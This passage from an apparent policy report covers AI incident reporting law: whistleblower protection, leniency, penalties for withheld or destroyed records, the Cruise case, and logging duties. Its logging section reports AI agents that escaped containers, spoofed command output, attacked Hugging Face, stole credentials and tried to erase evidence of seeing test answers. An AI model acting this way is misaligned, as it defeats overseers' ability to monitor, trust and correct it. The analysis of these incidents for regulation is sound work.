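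Four sets of rules, two of them only proposals, would help in different cases:

| Rules | Status | Whom they protect | What people can report | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and the general labour code | In force | Employees | Violations of law; for staff who handle serious risks, catastrophic dangers too | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Violations of the AI Act | None |
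| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Current and former employees, contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers | None |
| US FTC Whistleblower Act | Proposed | Current and former employees | Violations of consumer protection and antitrust law | Yes |

California's rules are quite strong for the people they cover. Under the California Legislature's text, a developer may not enter into a contract that stops risk staff from making a protected report. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, and that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages, which is probably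 the larger deterrent.

A danger counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, so the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies here too. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent's unauthorised internet access. A team member who told the state attorney general would have been protected only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the access posed a danger on that scale or that someone had broken a law. At that point she might well have had no reasonable cause to believe either.

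The EU's AI Office runs a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers and, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, a separate complaint tool for the public. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office should tell informants what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Protection against retaliation began on 2 August, too late for anyone deciding whether to report the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. This protection also depends on having a contract under EU law, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders. An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but would have to rely mainly on the office keeping her name secret.

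The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and lower the threshold. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed it as still in committee in June 2026. In the same month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, with double back pay and damages.

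Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but find several gaps. To report a danger, an informant would have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. That phrase has no settled meaning, so the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The bill also leaves out people who work for independent evaluators. A METR researcher who found that a developer had hidden test results would be neither the developer's employee nor its contractor, and the developer could cut off her access. The bill makes secrecy agreements unenforceable, but only after someone has spoken. Many employees won't know that, so the agreements may still keep them quiet. American securities law avoids this problem by making the agreement itself an offence, and one case led to an $18 million penalty.

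### Should informants be paid?

None of the three sets of rules on AI includes a reward for informants. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a bill that would create incentives for people who report to the Federal Trade Commission. The bill might help if a developer had lied to its customers about an incident, but not if the developer had only kept quiet about an agent escaping from a test.

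The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already pays informants 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. An employee of an AI developer could qualify if the company had misled investors. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic argued in 2006 that rewards for individual employees can deter cartels more effectively than leniency for companies alone.

Copying the SEC's percentages into California's law would achieve little, though. The penalty for failing to report an incident can't exceed $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. With the illustrative sanction of $100 million, the same share would be $30 million. That would attract informants, but it could also tempt someone to let a small problem grow.

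Rewards can also conflict with leniency. If a developer reports promptly and receives a full amnesty, there is no fine from which to pay the engineer who first reported the problem inside the company, so she would have done better to go straight to the authority. A fixed payment from a public fund avoids this if it also goes to employees whose internal warnings led to a self-report. The SEC usefully treats an employee who reports inside the company first and contacts the SEC within 120 days as having come to it on the date of her internal report.

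Protecting informants should come before offering them large rewards, because protection is cheaper and helps people who would never report for money. Large rewards may also be needed if too few people talk once they feel safe, but no AI regulator has had time to find out how many will.

### Designing the offer

Any developer that reports its own incident should qualify for leniency, along with any contractor or customer that knew about it. If two companies concealed the incident together, only the first to report it should receive the full reduction in penalties. A company's leniency agreement should cover employees who cooperate, and employees should be able to apply alone if the company won't.

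A deadline of 72 hours seems workable for a short first report, counted from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, with details to follow. American antitrust officials use a similar device called a marker, which holds a company's place in line for leniency while it gathers the evidence. The penalty discount should then shrink as the authority learns more, which is what Kaplow and Shavell recommend.

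A developer that meets the deadline should keep its discount even if an informant reported first, because the developer can't know whether one has. Suppose an earlier report would cancel the amnesty. In the illustrative case, a developer that sees a 10% chance of such a report has an expected loss of 30 if it comes forward, compared with 22.8 if it stays silent.

**Conduct covered.** Leniency should cover unintended incidents, including those caused by ordinary negligence. It shouldn't cover deliberate lawbreaking or cancel compensation for victims. Developers that report would therefore still face the collateral cost, but a law can reduce it. In the United States, companies that get amnesty for joining a cartel and help its victims in court pay ordinary damages instead of triple. If a similar rule cut the illustrative collateral cost from 20 to 12 for developers that report, a full amnesty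 would be just enough to make reporting worthwhile, even without informants.

A developer should lose its leniency if it lies about the facts, knowingly leaves out related incidents, destroys records, fails to repair the fault or punishes the employee who found it. It shouldn't lose leniency for an honest mistake about the cause. The authority needs to write these conditions precisely. In 2004 the US Justice Department withdrew an amnesty from the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen, saying the company had continued its cartel after discovering it. In 2007 a court found that Stolt-Nielsen had kept to the amnesty agreement, and dismissed the charges. If developers think an authority can change its mind, they will be slower to come forward.

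Staff will speak more freely to a safety investigator who can offer use immunity, a promise that nobody will use their statements against them in court. The immunity should apply to the individual and should not protect lies. It also shouldn't cover logs and other records that existed before the interview, or a developer could shield the most damaging evidence against it by having someone describe that evidence to the investigator.

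American law goes further and also bars prosecutors from using evidence derived from testimony compelled under immunity. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a former White House aide, because his immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Prosecutors should therefore file a sealed copy of their existing evidence before a safety interview, and keep their team away from the transcript. For civil suits, a sensible model is the rule for American air accidents, which keeps the safety board's conclusions about the cause out of damages cases but lets courts hear the underlying facts.

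### Does leniency reward carelessness?

Motta and Polo's warning also applies to AI. A developer may spend less on preventing the next incident if incidents cost it less.

How much leniency weakens a developer's incentive to take care depends on what would have happened without it. In the illustrative case with informants, a developer that hides an incident expects to lose 22.8. Under a full amnesty it reports and loses 20, so the amnesty weakens the incentive by 2.8, and a sanction of 2.8 would restore it. The incentive is still stronger than it was before informants had protection, when the developer's loss from an incident was only 12. The objection is much more serious when discovery was likely anyway. If the probability of discovery is 50%, a developer that stays silent expects to lose 60, and a full amnesty would cut that loss by two thirds. This is another reason for the discount to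 shrink as the evidence grows.

Amnesty should also be harder to get a second time. The aviation and environmental schemes both exclude some repeat offenders. An AI regulator could refuse the full penalty reduction for an incident that the developer's last promised fix should have prevented.

### Will developers report trivia to earn credit?

Leniency may attract mostly minor disclosures. The violations that companies disclosed in the early years of the Audit Policy were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than those the agency found itself. Companies may have been seeking credit, or the offer may have been too weak to attract reports of serious violations. Economists have found a similar risk with cartels. If confessing to one cartel earns leniency for another, companies may form minor cartels in order to confess to them.

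Reports of minor incidents do the most damage when they lead a regulator to relax its scrutiny. Suppose the illustrative developer hides a grave incident and reports ten trivial ones, and the regulator is so impressed that it stops auditing the developer. If audits accounted for the original 10% chance of discovery, only informants can now expose the grave incident, and the expected cost of hiding it falls from 22.8 to 12.

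A regulator can prevent this by granting leniency only for the incident in the report and never reducing audits because a developer reports often. It could also send near misses to a separate channel like NASA's, where reporting them earns no leniency on anything else. That channel would accept reports that seem trivial, because two flight crews' misreading of the same approach also seemed trivial until one crew crashed into a mountain.

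## Penalties for false, partial or destroyed records

A developer that reports an incident can still withhold part of what it knows. It might describe an agent's attack accurately but omit that staff had seen the same behaviour three months earlier. A leniency scheme can respond by cancelling the developer's discount, but this only restores the part of the penalty that the discount had removed. If the incident itself broke no law, there is no penalty to restore, so the threat of losing the discount has no deterrent effect.

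### Why lying needs its own penalty

If an authority could punish a false answer only by increasing the sanction for the incident, a developer whose incident was legal could lie about it without penalty. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, fell below California's threshold for a reportable incident. A developer already facing the highest possible sanction could also lie without penalty, because the authority could not raise the sanction further. A successful lie might also prevent the authority from proving the incident at all.

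The penalty for misleading an investigator should therefore apply whatever the investigation finds, even if it finds that the developer did nothing else wrong.

### How large the penalty should be

In the illustrative case, suppose a developer has reported an incident but could withhold the part that makes it look worst. Disclosing that part would cost it 30 in extra sanctions, lawsuits and lost sales. If it withholds the part, the investigator's checks reveal it with probability *m*, and the developer then loses the 30 anyway, plus a penalty *F* for withholding. The developer does at least as well by telling the whole truth if:

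30 ≤ *m*(30 + *F*), which means *F* ≥ 30(1 − *m*)/*m*

Destroying a record calls for a larger penalty than withholding it. If an investigator finds a withheld record, the developer also suffers the loss of 30 it was trying to avoid. If the investigator finds only that someone destroyed the record, its contents stay secret and the developer escapes that loss. The penalty for destruction must therefore be at least 30/*m*, which is always 30 more than the minimum penalty for withholding.

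| Chance that checks reveal it (*m*) | Minimum penalty for withholding | Minimum penalty for destroying |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 570 | 600 |
| 10% | 270 | 300 |
| 25% | 90 | 120 |
| 40% | 45 | 75 |
| 75% | 10 | 40 |

If the two penalties were equal, a developer that expected checks to be as likely to detect shredding as hiding would do better to shred the record than to hide it. An adverse inference can make up some or all of the missing 30 by treating the lost record as if it contained the worst possible evidence against the developer.

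The illustrative developer would be 100 worse off if it lost a full amnesty. That loss is enough to deter withholding if *m* is at least 23%, so a separate penalty matters most where checks are weak or the incident carries no sanction.

Better checks also help honest developers. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of leaving the record out by accident, and the law treats accidents the same as lies. Its expected penalty is only slightly higher when *m* is 5% (2.9) than when *m* is 40% (1.8). But when *m* is 5%, a developer caught making this mistake pays 570, which might bankrupt it. A rule-maker can avoid fines of that size by raising *m* through the sampling and cross-checking described in "Checking that the data are complete and authentic".

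### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company controlled by General Motors, is the best-documented case of a developer giving regulators a partial account. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

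Cruise later had the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigate its conduct. According to the findings Cruise published, more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials on 3 October, knew about the dragging before those meetings. The employees giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video, let the "video speak for itself" and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The law firm found that Cruise's employees "remained silent" when the picture froze, according to Gizmodo.

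Three regulators received different versions:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, heard a spoken summary that left out the dragging, and that part of the video did not play. Cruise gave it a copy of the full video the same day. But the written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, as the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a second report on 11 October had the same gap, and Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.
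- The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) saw footage that ended when the car first stopped, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). It learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the department the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, which also attended the meeting, supported the department's account.
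- The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, heard by telephone that the car had stopped on impact and contacted Cruise's remote assistance staff. It asked for video on 5 October and received it on 19 October. These dates come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), which also objects to a blog post of 24 October in which Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators.

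Cruise gave NHTSA a video of its car dragging a pedestrian and still filed a false report. A developer that supplies raw records therefore still needs to tell investigators what is in them. An AI developer could likewise file a false report while handing over a thousand transcripts that show what happened, each too long for an investigator to check closely.

### What it cost Cruise

| Authority | Date | Sanction | Reason |
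|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Immediate suspension of driverless permits | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | 15 days without a full account |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | Two incomplete crash reports |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | A false record in a federal investigation |

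If Cruise breaks its agreement with the Justice Department, prosecutors can revive the criminal charge. They settled partly because Cruise had published the law firm's findings, shared some privileged documents and removed the employees responsible.

The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $7,500 a day, the most allowed under the rule it applied, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a commission judge asked it to explain why it shouldn't pay the full amount. The commission's original ruling had also cited a law allowing fines of up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counting separately, which would have brought the total to $1.5 million.

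The three fines totaled about $2.1 million. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise cost General Motors $1.3 billion in 2024, so the fines equaled about fourteen hours of that spending.

Whether the fines exceeded what Cruise might have gained by hiding information depends on how likely regulators were to find out. At a 95% chance of discovery, fines of $2.1 million are enough to deter a company from hiding something that would cost it up to $40 million if disclosed. At a 50% chance, that limit falls to $2.1 million. Cruise's chance of discovery was high because the crash happened on a city street, injured a member of the public and involved several agencies that could compare information. An AI developer whose agent misbehaves inside its own data centre is much less likely to be found out.

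The suspension did far more damage than the fines. Cruise stopped its driverless service, recalled all 950 cars, lost its chief executive and cut a quarter of its staff, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, which also mentions a reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, but it had other reasons to do so, as KQED puts Cruise's operating losses at more than $10 billion since 2016. Much of the damage would have followed from the crash alone. The DMV suspended the permits for both unsafe driving and misrepresentation, so other companies can't tell from its order how severe the penalty would be for misrepresentation alone.

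Accounts of Cruise's intentions differ. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed over 200,000 documents, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Yet Cruise later admitted to a charge of supplying a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Both accounts could be right, because the firm's finding was mainly about the spoken briefings and the charge was about the written report. But Quinn Emanuel had some reason to go easy on its client, and Cruise may have admitted more than it believed in order to avoid a trial.

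### Fines in merger and cartel cases

Competition authorities have more practice at punishing partial answers, because the companies they investigate hold most of the facts. When two companies merge, the European Commission can fine them up to 1% of their turnover for deliberately or negligently giving it incorrect or misleading information.

In 2014, while seeking approval to buy WhatsApp, Facebook twice told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link them. The Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) says that matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff knew it. The Commission called the breach "at least negligent" but left the merger approval in place, because it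 had also assessed the deal on the assumption that matching was possible. The fine did not depend on whether the false answer had changed the outcome, and AI law needs to treat false answers the same way.

The fine was about 0.6% of the $19 billion that Rappler gives as the price of WhatsApp. Facebook gained little from the answer, but it couldn't have known that in 2014. Suppose the deal was worth $2 billion more to Facebook than it paid. A false answer that raised the chance of approval by six percentage points would then have been worth as much as the fine, even if discovery had been certain. Discovery was far from certain, since the truth emerged from WhatsApp's own announcement. The maximum fine was about twice as high, according to Agence Europe, but the Commission gave Facebook credit for admitting the breach.

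The Commission later fined General Electric €52 million and Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for misleading it in merger reviews.

A much smaller case is closer to an incident investigation. In September 2025 the Commission fined Eurofield, a maker of artificial turf, and its former parent about €172,000 for an incomplete reply during a competition inquiry. This was its first such fine in an antitrust case, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025). The Commission's statement, reproduced by CDE Almería, says officials noticed the gap by comparing Eurofield's reply with documents they had collected in surprise inspections. They raised their concerns with the company and asked again by formal decision, but it still left documents out.

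The Commission set the fine at 0.3% of turnover and then cut it by 30% for cooperation, which implies a turnover of about €82 million. A fine for price-fixing can reach 10% of turnover, or about €8 million for companies of that size. If the missing documents would have led to a fine that large, even the maximum 1% penalty for withholding them would have deterred the companies only if discovery was at least 91% likely. The main inquiry was still open when the Commission imposed the fine for withholding documents, so hiding them may have saved the companies much less.

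Discounts after discovery also weaken the penalty. A 30% cut would reduce the illustrative penalty of 45 to 31.5, which deters withholding only if *m* is at least 49%. An authority that expects to give such discounts should set the initial penalty at 64. It may still be right to give them, because Eurofield and its former parent handed over extra information that the Commission hadn't known was missing.

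The Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million in 2024 over messages deleted from a mobile phone during an inspection. The fine was more than ninety times Eurofield's, but International Flavors & Fragrances is a much larger company.

Companies that violate American merger law can be fined up to $53,088 a day, according to Akerman, a law firm. The largest penalty so far is the $250 million that the investment firm KKR agreed to pay in August 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). The Justice Department had accused KKR of breaking the law on at least 16 deals by withholding and altering documents and by failing to make some required filings. It had asked for $650 million. The settlement was about 1% of the deals' combined value. KKR disputes the department's description of its conduct and, according to Outlook Business' *KKR will pay $250 million to settle a US DOJ case*, says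 that its outside law firms will reimburse the whole penalty. If they do, the penalty gives the law firms a strong reason to be more careful but gives KKR less of one.

KKR also faces a provisional European charge of giving misleading information about its purchase of a telephone network. Morningstar's *KKR Sent Formal Objection by EU Over Information Provided in NetCo Deal* (2026) reports that the Commission opened that inquiry after complaints from third parties. The Facebook, Eurofield and telephone network cases all began with information from sources other than the company's answers, so an AI regulator should not count on finding false statements by reading a developer's answers more closely.

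### What AI laws allow

The table below applies current penalties to a hypothetical developer with a turnover of 10 billion, treating all currencies as equal in value. The last two columns give the lowest chance of discovery at which the maximum fine would deter the developer from hiding a whole incident with a collateral cost of 20, or part of one that would cost it 30. Both columns are calculated as if the incident itself carried no fine.

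| Rule | What it punishes | Maximum fine, in millions | To deter hiding an incident | To deter hiding a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission about general-purpose models | 300 (3% of turnover) | 6.25% | 9% |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | The same in answers to national authorities | 100 (1% of turnover) | 17% | 23% |
| California, SB 53 | Failure to report; materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 1 per violation | 95% | 97% |
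| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Failure to report; false statements | 1, then 3 for later violations | 95%, then 87% | 97%, then 91% |
| US criminal law | Knowingly false statements to federal agencies; records falsified or destroyed to obstruct them | 0.5, or twice the gain or loss | 98%, or 33% | 98%, or 33% |

Only the European fines are close to large enough to deter developers from hiding incidents. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could fine OpenAI or Anthropic up to 3% of yearly sales. Small developers could also face large fines, because the cap for general-purpose models is never below €15 million. With a €15 million fine, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 57% to deter a developer from hiding the illustrative incident.

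Actual fines may be much lower than the cap. Discovery would have to be 12% likely if the Commission fined the illustrative developer half the maximum, as it did with Facebook, and 24% likely if it fined the developer about a fifth, as it did with Eurofield.

Under European antitrust law, the European Commission can fine a company for an incomplete reply only if it requested the information by formal decision. The AI Act also ties its fines to formal requests, which must warn the developer about the penalty. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission documents voluntarily. It's unclear whether a gap in those documents could lead to a fine. An authority should therefore repeat its important questions in a formal request, even if it thinks it already has the answers.

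If a court decided that the Act's research exemption covers the escapes, a developer might also argue that the Commission had no right to ask about them and so can't punish a false or incomplete answer. Legislators could prevent this by making the duty to answer truthfully apply even while the law's scope is in dispute.

California's ban on false statements is narrower. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so it might not apply to a lie about an ordinary hacking incident. It also sensibly exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The cap on penalties is a larger problem. Once a developer has incurred a $1 million penalty for failing to report, staying silent for another month may cost it nothing more. A daily penalty, like the one in American merger law, would give it a continuing reason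 to report.

American criminal penalties for false or destroyed records are more serious for individuals than for companies. A false statement to a federal agency can bring five years in prison, and falsifying or destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring twenty, even if the investigation hasn't started yet. Companies usually face a fine of at most $500,000 for a felony, which is what Cruise paid. But a court can instead impose a fine of twice what the offender gained or the victim lost. If the court counted an avoided loss as a gain, the fine would rise with the amount the company saved by hiding the information, and a one in three chance of discovery would be enough to cancel the expected gain, whatever its size. Prosecutors would first have to prove the amount, which is hard when the gain is what the company would have lost in lawsuits that nobody filed.

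None of these rules would clearly punish a developer for lying to investigators it had invited, such as Wijk's team. A legislature could extend the penalties to answers given to any evaluator whose report a regulator relies on.

### Telling a partial answer from an honest mistake

A rule against selective disclosure should catch what Cruise did without punishing a company like Anthropic, whose first search missed an incident. A developer could be liable if all four of these statements are true:

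1. It knew about the missing record or fact, or would have known after a reasonable search.
2. The missing material would have changed how a reasonable investigator understood the answer.
3. The answer itself neither included the material nor listed it as withheld.
4. It didn't correct the answer within a fixed time after learning of the gap.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA would meet all four conditions if the deadline for corrections were, for example, ten days. Neither report mentioned the dragging, and Cruise took a month to correct them, although it had sent the full video separately. Anthropic's July announcement doesn't meet the last condition, because the company disclosed the fourth incident after its staff found it. The first 285 transcripts that OpenAI supplied are harder to judge, because outsiders don't know when the company learned that its search had missed most of the activity.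 Its liability would depend on that date if it had sent the transcripts in reply to a formal request.

**Duties to correct.** NHTSA requires a first crash report within one day and an update on the tenth day. After that, a company that receives important new information must file another update by the fifteenth of the following month. AI incident reports need similar deadlines, because early accounts are often wrong. A developer should avoid a penalty only if it corrects its report before the investigator points out the gap. Otherwise, it could withhold the worst part until someone was about to find it. After one false report, it also makes sense to check the older ones. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four.

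**Signed attestations.** Each formal answer should come with a signed statement of which systems the developer searched, what it withheld, and whether the signatory knows of anything important that the answer leaves out. The last part would have required someone at Cruise to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian or sign a false statement. In American merger reviews, companies already certify that their answers are complete, and a false certificate is punishable by itself. A&O Shearman's list of recent penalties for poor merger information includes the $1.1 million that the home-care company Amedisys paid in 2025 over a false certificate. UnitedHealth was buying Amedisys for about $3.3 billion, so this fine too was small relative to the deal.

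A fine on the company may not worry the manager who decides what to leave out. The person who signs for the company should therefore be a senior executive with the authority to order a search, and she should be liable if she knowingly signs something false or fails to make reasonable enquiries. Britain's Online Safety Act works roughly this way. The regulator can require a company to name a senior manager, who commits an offence if the company gives false information and she didn't take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The law should also stop the company from paying the executive's fine. But she shouldn't be liable for honest errors, because careful people would then refuse to sign, or would add so many qualifications that the statement meant nothing.

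**Grading by intent.** California's utilities commission can punish a misleading omission without proving intent, European fines require at least negligence, and the American crimes require knowledge or intent. An AI law could grade penalties by intent, with none for a reasonable mistake that the developer corrects, a moderate one for carelessness and a severe one for a deliberate omission or destruction. But some deliberate omissions will be punished as carelessness, so the severe penalty has to be high enough to keep the average penalty for deliberate omissions at the required level. Suppose *m* is 40% and investigators can prove intent in only half of the deliberate cases they find. If the penalty for carelessness is 15, the penalty for a proven deliberate omission has to be 75 for the average to reach the required 45.

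### When lawyers tell staff to say less

Heavy penalties could make the evidence worse. If any wrong sentence might cost the developer millions, lawyers will review every answer, remove guesses and tell engineers not to discuss the incident in writing. Investigators would lose the early, uncertain theories that often point to the cause. OpenAI researchers spoke openly to Wijk's team, but might have been much more guarded if a mistaken remark could have led to a fine.

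The objection is strongest against rules that punish only false statements, because saying little is then the safest course. Cruise's staff said nothing false when they let a frozen video pass without comment. If the law also punishes important omissions, a lawyer who advises silence exposes the client to the same penalty as one who approves a lie. The more likely problem is then that the developer hands over everything, relevant or not. Investigators can limit this by requiring a short summary of the most important facts with each delivery and having the attestation cover it.

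Rule-makers can also choose which false statements to penalize. Engineers should be able to speculate in an interview without being fined if they are wrong. The company should then have to confirm or correct the important facts in writing within a few days. Under that rule, Cruise would not have been fined for its telephone call to the utilities commission if it had sent an accurate written account by the end of the week.

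The company's theories about why a model misbehaved should have similar protection, as long as the company labels them provisional and discloses any test results that contradict them.

Penalties for bad answers do little about records that were never made. A developer that tells its staff to discuss incidents only by telephone leaves no record to withhold, and *m* for those conversations is close to zero. No affordable fine can make up for that, so the law has to specify which records a developer must create.

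## What developers should be required to log

OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face attack included the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI stored them where the agents apparently couldn't edit past entries. But the logs had gaps that slowed the investigation and made its findings less certain. A logging rule could have prevented most of these gaps.

### What the gaps cost at OpenAI

The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Yet other systems had recorded parts of the attack to the minute. According to OpenAI's technical report, a Hugging Face server opened the agents' malicious dataset at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and stolen credentials appeared on the message board at 05:04. If every action in the transcripts had had a timestamp from the same clock, anyone could have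 matched the two sets of records directly.

A container reset deleted the latest part of an agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written but couldn't remember sending. The resets erased little of the activity, but some agents wanted to trigger one deliberately to remove evidence that they had seen a test's answer. The investigators found no sign that any agent had succeeded by 13 July, though they note that a successful attempt could have erased its own traces.

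The transcripts of many agents from two separate batches stop at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. They would know if the developer had logged a one-line reason for the end of each run.

The transcripts also recorded the command an agent asked for, which wasn't always the command that ran. Agents broke out of their containers and replaced the program that carried out their commands. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". To catch such fakes reliably, OpenAI would have needed a second record, made outside the virtual machine that the agents had broken into.

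The records from before the attack also had a gap. Until early July, many research runs shared a login for Artifactory, OpenAI's software store, so the login alone couldn't identify which agent made a request. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs on 5 and 6 July, before the attack began, but anyone reconstructing the earlier activity would need other evidence to tell which agent did what.

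### What existing rules would have captured

The EU's AI Act has detailed logging rules only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. *Article 12* (Future of Life Institute) requires these systems to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

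Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, especially on data protection, sets a different period. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for companies that use such systems. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so logs that a cloud host controls could be exempt from both.

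None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The delay was partly because technical standards were late. ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on logging for AI systems, is meant to supply some of the missing detail. It sets out common capabilities and a shared format for recording events, to be used alongside a company's own risk management. That could make logs from different developers easier to compare, but a standard can't by itself require anyone to log an internal test.

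Rules for automated vehicles are more specific. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane, requires the car to record each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a serious fault. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to about a second, and the recorder must hold 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use. China's mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026 and also requires continuous data from the period around a collision.

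| Rule | What it would have captured of the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Nothing, even if they had been in force, because a hacking test is not a high-risk use |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Perhaps the agents' actions and errors, if OpenAI had chosen to apply it to internal tests |
| UN Regulation No. 157, adapted to AI agents | When each run started and ended and when a safeguard failed, but no commands or reasoning |
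| GB 44497-2024, adapted to AI agents | The same, plus the period around the break-in, if something had detected it at the time |

Vehicle recorders work well because a crash is sudden and a sensor can detect it. An AI incident may develop over weeks without a sudden event to trigger a recorder. According to OpenAI, its agents' first known write to Artifactory was on 20 April, almost three months before the attack. A recorder that saved only the minutes around an alarm would have missed the build-up.

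The biggest gap in these rules is internal testing. The 2026 breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic all happened during tests, which no logging rule clearly covered.

### Which systems and which events

Developers should log every run in which a frontier model can use tools, whether the run is for training, testing, the company's own work or a customer. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' reasoning for some time, but it had concentrated on staff using models to write code rather than on research runs. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, but it suggests that monitoring more runs can help prevent incidents as well as explain them.

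Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete inputs and outputs for the model and for every other part of the system, such as filters and the code that runs its commands. Each entry should identify the component, the session and the time. For tools, they also want the state before and after the agent acted, any errors, and how the agent got access. Adding what was missing at OpenAI gives five kinds of record:

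| Record | Minimum detail | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Every prompt, retrieved document, output and piece of written reasoning | What the agent had in front of it and how it explained its actions |
| Actions | The command requested, the command that ran, the result and a login unique to the agent | Whether the transcript matches what happened |
| Environment | Starts, resets and endings, with reasons; network connections; changes in permissions | Whether the agent stopped or only the log did |
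| Configuration | Versions of the model and surrounding code, system prompt, random seed, and which safeguards were on | How to repeat the incident |
| Staff decisions | Each safety alert, who handled it, what they decided and why | What the developer knew, and when |

The last row is for conversations that would otherwise go unrecorded. For example, the OpenAI staff who followed up on the security alert of 27 June advised that the test didn't need to stop. They may have had sensible reasons, and two sentences written that day would be better evidence of those reasons than anyone's memory months later.

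Developers should have to keep the model, its settings and its exact inputs, but not everything the model computes. With these, the model's internal numbers can be recomputed for the few moments that matter, which takes far less storage than saving them all. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 numbers in each layer for every token, at two bytes per number. Saving them would take 2 million bytes per token, compared with about 4 for the text. The recomputed numbers may not match the originals perfectly, but they should usually be close enough to test an explanation.

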